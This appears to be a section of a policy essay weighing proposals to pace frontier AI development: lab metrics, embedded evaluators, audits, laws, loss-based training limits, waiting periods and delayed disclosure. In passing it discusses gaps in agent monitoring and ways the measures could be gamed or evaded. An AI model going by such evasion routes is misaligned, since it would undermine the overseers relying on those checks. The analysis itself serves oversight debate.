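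Since September 2026, companies, officials and critics have proposed several remedies. Most are meant to make AI development safer, and any help they give in ranking developers is a by-product.

### Anthropic's three measures

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow down. Five days later his company, Anthropic, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic explained its methods so that other companies could use them.

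Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If rivals published the same figure, outsiders could guess which company was likely to speed up, but they couldn't calculate the speedup from that figure alone. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR put Anthropic's actual acceleration at about 1.9 times. AI also speeds up work that people lead, and more computing power helps too.

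A company could raise the share of work that AI leads without AI doing any more of it. If the company counts tasks and AI leads 26 out of 100, splitting each of those 26 in two would raise the share from 26% to 41% (52 out of 126). Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led the work, and a different model might produce different ratings.

Computing power is easier to check. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts all leave records outside the company. How a company divides its computing power between uses is harder to verify than the total. The same chips can train a model one day and run it for staff the next, and when a model writes practice problems for its successor, a company could count that as training or ordinary use. Disclosing the split would also show rivals how much computing power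 the company was putting into experiments compared with sales.

The figures on oversight concern safety and are almost no help in judging a lead. They can also mislead, because a company that monitors 99% of its agents' actions may be missing the 1% that matter. OpenAI's unmonitored reinforcement learning runs show how much a company can leave unmonitored.

None of the three measures shows how capable a company's best internal model is, so a company could publish all of them every month without revealing whether it was ahead.

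### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like the ones above. Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun, and he wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company.

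To compare rival companies, a single evaluator would have to work inside several of them, as METR did in early 2026 when four companies gave it access to their best internal models. That access may give an evaluator a better idea of how the leading companies rank than their own executives have.

The evaluator's independence matters a great deal. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations but also uses free model access from companies for its own research and engineering. Anthropic had invited METR in. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose not to invite that evaluator again, and evaluators know this. A legal right of access would remove the pressure this puts on them.

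Companies can also steer what evaluators see, for example by delaying the release of awkward records to them. And someone who works at two rivals carries secrets between them, even unintentionally. Companies will therefore insist on redactions, as Anthropic did when it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It would help to agree in advance which kinds of finding a company may not redact. One example is the date staff first used a model, since rivals couldn't learn from it how to build one.

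### Auditors under the White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company reviews its own risks, outside auditors and evaluators check them, and the board then independently reviews the auditors' reports.

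The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor, but there is no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and the board reviews are due in January. This order is odd, because companies will be hiring auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors should apply.

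It isn't clear who will check the auditors. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the government's task force on AI and may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one, but a federal agency supervises it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The task force has since sounded sterner, telling companies in October to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

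Even good audits under the Accord would reveal little about who is ahead. The auditors check whether a company's controls work, and its board can keep their reports private. The advantage is that rivals learn almost nothing. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer has signed the Accord.

### What the law requires

California already requires more than the Accord. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from its internal use of its models. It must also send the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The public can't request these summaries. A company must publish a report on a new frontier model when it releases the model, but not when its staff start using it.

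The California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than that. Some of the world's strongest models may therefore fall outside the definition, although that could depend on how officials count the later stages of training.

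New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wants a federal law to also require regular risk reports and a published review by an independent evaluator. The federal threshold would be 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, but the law would cover only companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

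The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for models that may pose a "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which can happen well before release. It must also assess the risks and report serious incidents, mostly to officials rather than the public.

Lawyers can argue about whether these duties apply to a model the company never releases. The Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. But the preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

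None of these laws requires a company to publish an internal model's scores or the date its staff started using it. Regulators get some information about hidden models, mostly about risk, while the public gets descriptions of procedures.

### Common limits on training

In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No company would train past a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

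Under a limit based on loss, every participating company would have to measure its loss in a comparable way, and outsiders and rivals would learn how close each one was to the limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who preferred limits on loss to limits on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on chips alone wouldn't account for.

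Kaplan replied that loss has drawbacks that a complete system would need to make up for. One drawback, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have allowed that entire 22-point gain.

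Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods. Suppose a company stops at a loss of 0.70 for six months while its researchers keep working. At OpenAI's recent pace, they could find improvements that lower the loss by about 0.08. When the limit lifts, the company's next model could go straight to 0.62, the kind of jump the limit was meant to prevent.

Differences in tokenizers would also distort a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Without an adjustment, Anthropic would look closer to a fixed limit than it was. OpenAI employees answered that nobody had proposed a specific rule yet and that the adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim replied that a good-faith proposal wouldn't leave the other side to explain why the rule was unfair.

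The adjustment is indeed simple if both models predict the same text. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* rescales a model's loss to another model's token count:

adjusted loss = loss × (model's own tokens / reference model's tokens)

A model with a loss of 0.60 that uses 25% more tokens than the reference has an adjusted loss of 0.75. Without the adjustment, the model would appear to have broken a lower limit of 0.70.

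Getting companies to use the same text is harder. An outside body would need a secret collection of text that no developer had trained on, and a secure way to run each company's internal models on it. Even then, companies could cheat. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily raise a model's loss with little damage to the abilities it cares about. For example, if 5% of the test's tokens are formatting marks and the developer lets the model's loss on them rise by 1, the average loss rises by 0.05. A model that would have scored 0.66 then scores 0.71 and appears to be within the limit. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage was possible but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

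The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would instead attach the limits to automated research. If a company crossed a threshold for a dangerous kind of automation, incentives would push it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This is closer to the actual worry, but it depends on measures like Anthropic's 26%, which are much easier to dispute than a loss.

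### Waiting periods

Amodei suggested in November that the law should make a company wait before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and accused Amodei of wanting to slow to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate. He imagines six further generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, and 14-day waits would add up to 84 days over that period.

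The real delay would be even shorter, because research continues with the old model during the wait. If the new model makes research 30% faster, a 14-day wait delays the company by about three days, and a 90-day wait by about three weeks. If the new model doubles the speed, the delays rise to 7 and 45 days. So the rule would have little effect now and more as AI took over more of the research.

Companies could get round a waiting period, for example by "training" a model for months while staff used unfinished versions, or by describing capability research as safety research. Only someone with access to a company's records could check, so a waiting period needs evaluators inside the company. Rivals and the public could not learn who was ahead from a waiting period alone.

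Patel wants to add the condition that a company can't use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they liked over safeguards before release. But outsiders would have had at least three months to test any model used for AI research, and a company could no longer build up a hidden lead by using secret models to make better ones.

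One objection is that releasing a dangerous model helps criminals. Patel answers that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next AI. He compares keeping such a model for internal use to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it isn't safe to take to the park. In his view, a company must solve every problem that release poses, and others besides, before it lets a model build its successor.

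Good monitoring helps with both problems, as he argues. But a public model has to stay safe when millions of strangers use it, some of them malicious, while the users of an internal model are staff the company has vetted. A model could be completely loyal to its developer and still give dangerous help to a stranger with a clever prompt.

Patel's rule could also put pressure on safety checks. Amodei's waiting period starts when training ends, so a company can test a model during the wait without adding any delay. Patel's starts at release, so every extra week of testing delays the successor by a week. With a release lag of one to three months, a new model couldn't help with research until four to six months after training. A company in a close race would be tempted to shorten testing, the part of the delay it controls, so the rule would probably need a minimum standard for pre-release testing.

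Patel accepts that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. But outside testers then couldn't measure how well the models do this research, the ability that matters most for the next model, unless the company gave them special access.

### Do such rules protect the leader?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race" and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or wanting rules that serve its own interests.

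Whether a rule protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose the leader's model has a loss of 0.74, the follower's has 0.80, and both companies lower their loss by 0.12 a year. The leader is then six months ahead. Under a common limit of 0.70, the leader has to stop after four months, and the follower reaches the limit six months later, which ends the lead in pretraining. A waiting period that delays both companies equally would leave the leader six months ahead. The criticism that rules protect leaders therefore applies more to waiting periods than to common limits, unless the leader gets to set a limit that it has already passed.

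Rules also cost money to follow, which burdens small companies more than large ones, but Anthropic's proposed size thresholds would exempt most small developers. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability just because they followed the rules. Mowshowitz quotes and supports these passages. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Karpf's question about who decides is still a good one, because even a sensible rule can reflect the interests of the company that drafted it.

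### Correcting false alarms without speeding up the race

Better information would have prevented much of the panic over Soviet missiles and DeepSeek's R1. But accurate information can also cause alarm. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's findings about Anthropic had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. A rival could read the same findings and decide to speed up its own development.

The theory of races gives no general answer about whether openness helps, since openness can reveal a comfortable lead or a rival's restraint, but it can also reveal a near tie. At the end of 2026 it is more likely to reveal a near tie, given the short leads Amodei described in the essay Lotz reported on.

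Much therefore depends on who receives the information and in how much detail.

| | Full publication | Confidential report to a regulator | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public learns | Scores, dates and methods | Little or nothing | Main conclusions |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the skill, though not the raw records | Officials, if they have the staff | Evaluators who have seen the evidence |
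| How a company could game it | Choosing favourable measures | Overwhelming officials with detail | Redacting or using vague wording |
| What rivals learn | Their position and some useful methods | Nothing, unless it leaks | Their rough position |

Full publication does the most to correct mistakes, but it gives useful methods to every rival, including those beyond the reach of American or European rules. Confidential reporting, of which California's quarterly summaries are a modest version, avoids this. Confidential reporting can keep a government from acting on a false belief, but it wouldn't have reassured the investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025. A government that sees itself in a race may also use what it learns to push its companies to go faster.

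Summaries are a compromise that can work. Although much of the evidence was redacted, METR's published conclusions were enough for Cotra to argue that Anthropic had passed its own threshold. An outside evaluator should write the summary, because a summary can be true and still mislead readers, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows.

A regulator can't avoid the trade-off by announcing only the reassuring results. If it published a finding only when one company had a large lead, people would soon understand that silence meant a close race.

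Delayed publication is more promising. If companies published their models' scores and internal dates six months late, rivals would learn little they could use, because a company that finishes a new model every three months would be two models further on by then. Outsiders could still check which past claims had been true, and companies would know to expect this. Combined with timely summaries from evaluators who work in several companies, delayed publication would probably give the public most of what it needs, with tolerable drawbacks. It would do nothing about developers that refuse to take part.

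### How to read a claim that a company is ahead

Until something like this exists, readers have to judge such claims from what companies choose to publish. Five questions catch most of the problems.

1. Which model is it? The tested version may be unreleased, customised for the test like Meta's entry on Arena, or free of the safeguards that customers get.
2. Who tested it? A developer may not have tried as hard with a rival's model as with its own. An outside tester may still depend on the developer for access.
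3. Under what conditions? Check that both models had the same number of attempts, the same tools and similar computing power, and that the difference is larger than the margin of error.
4. On what date? A rival may have released a better model since. If the claim is about months, check whether they run from the end of training, first internal use or public release.
5. What is missing? Look for benchmarks, competitors and failed attempts that the company left out. If nobody has compared the rivals' internal models, the claim can only be about the models they have released.
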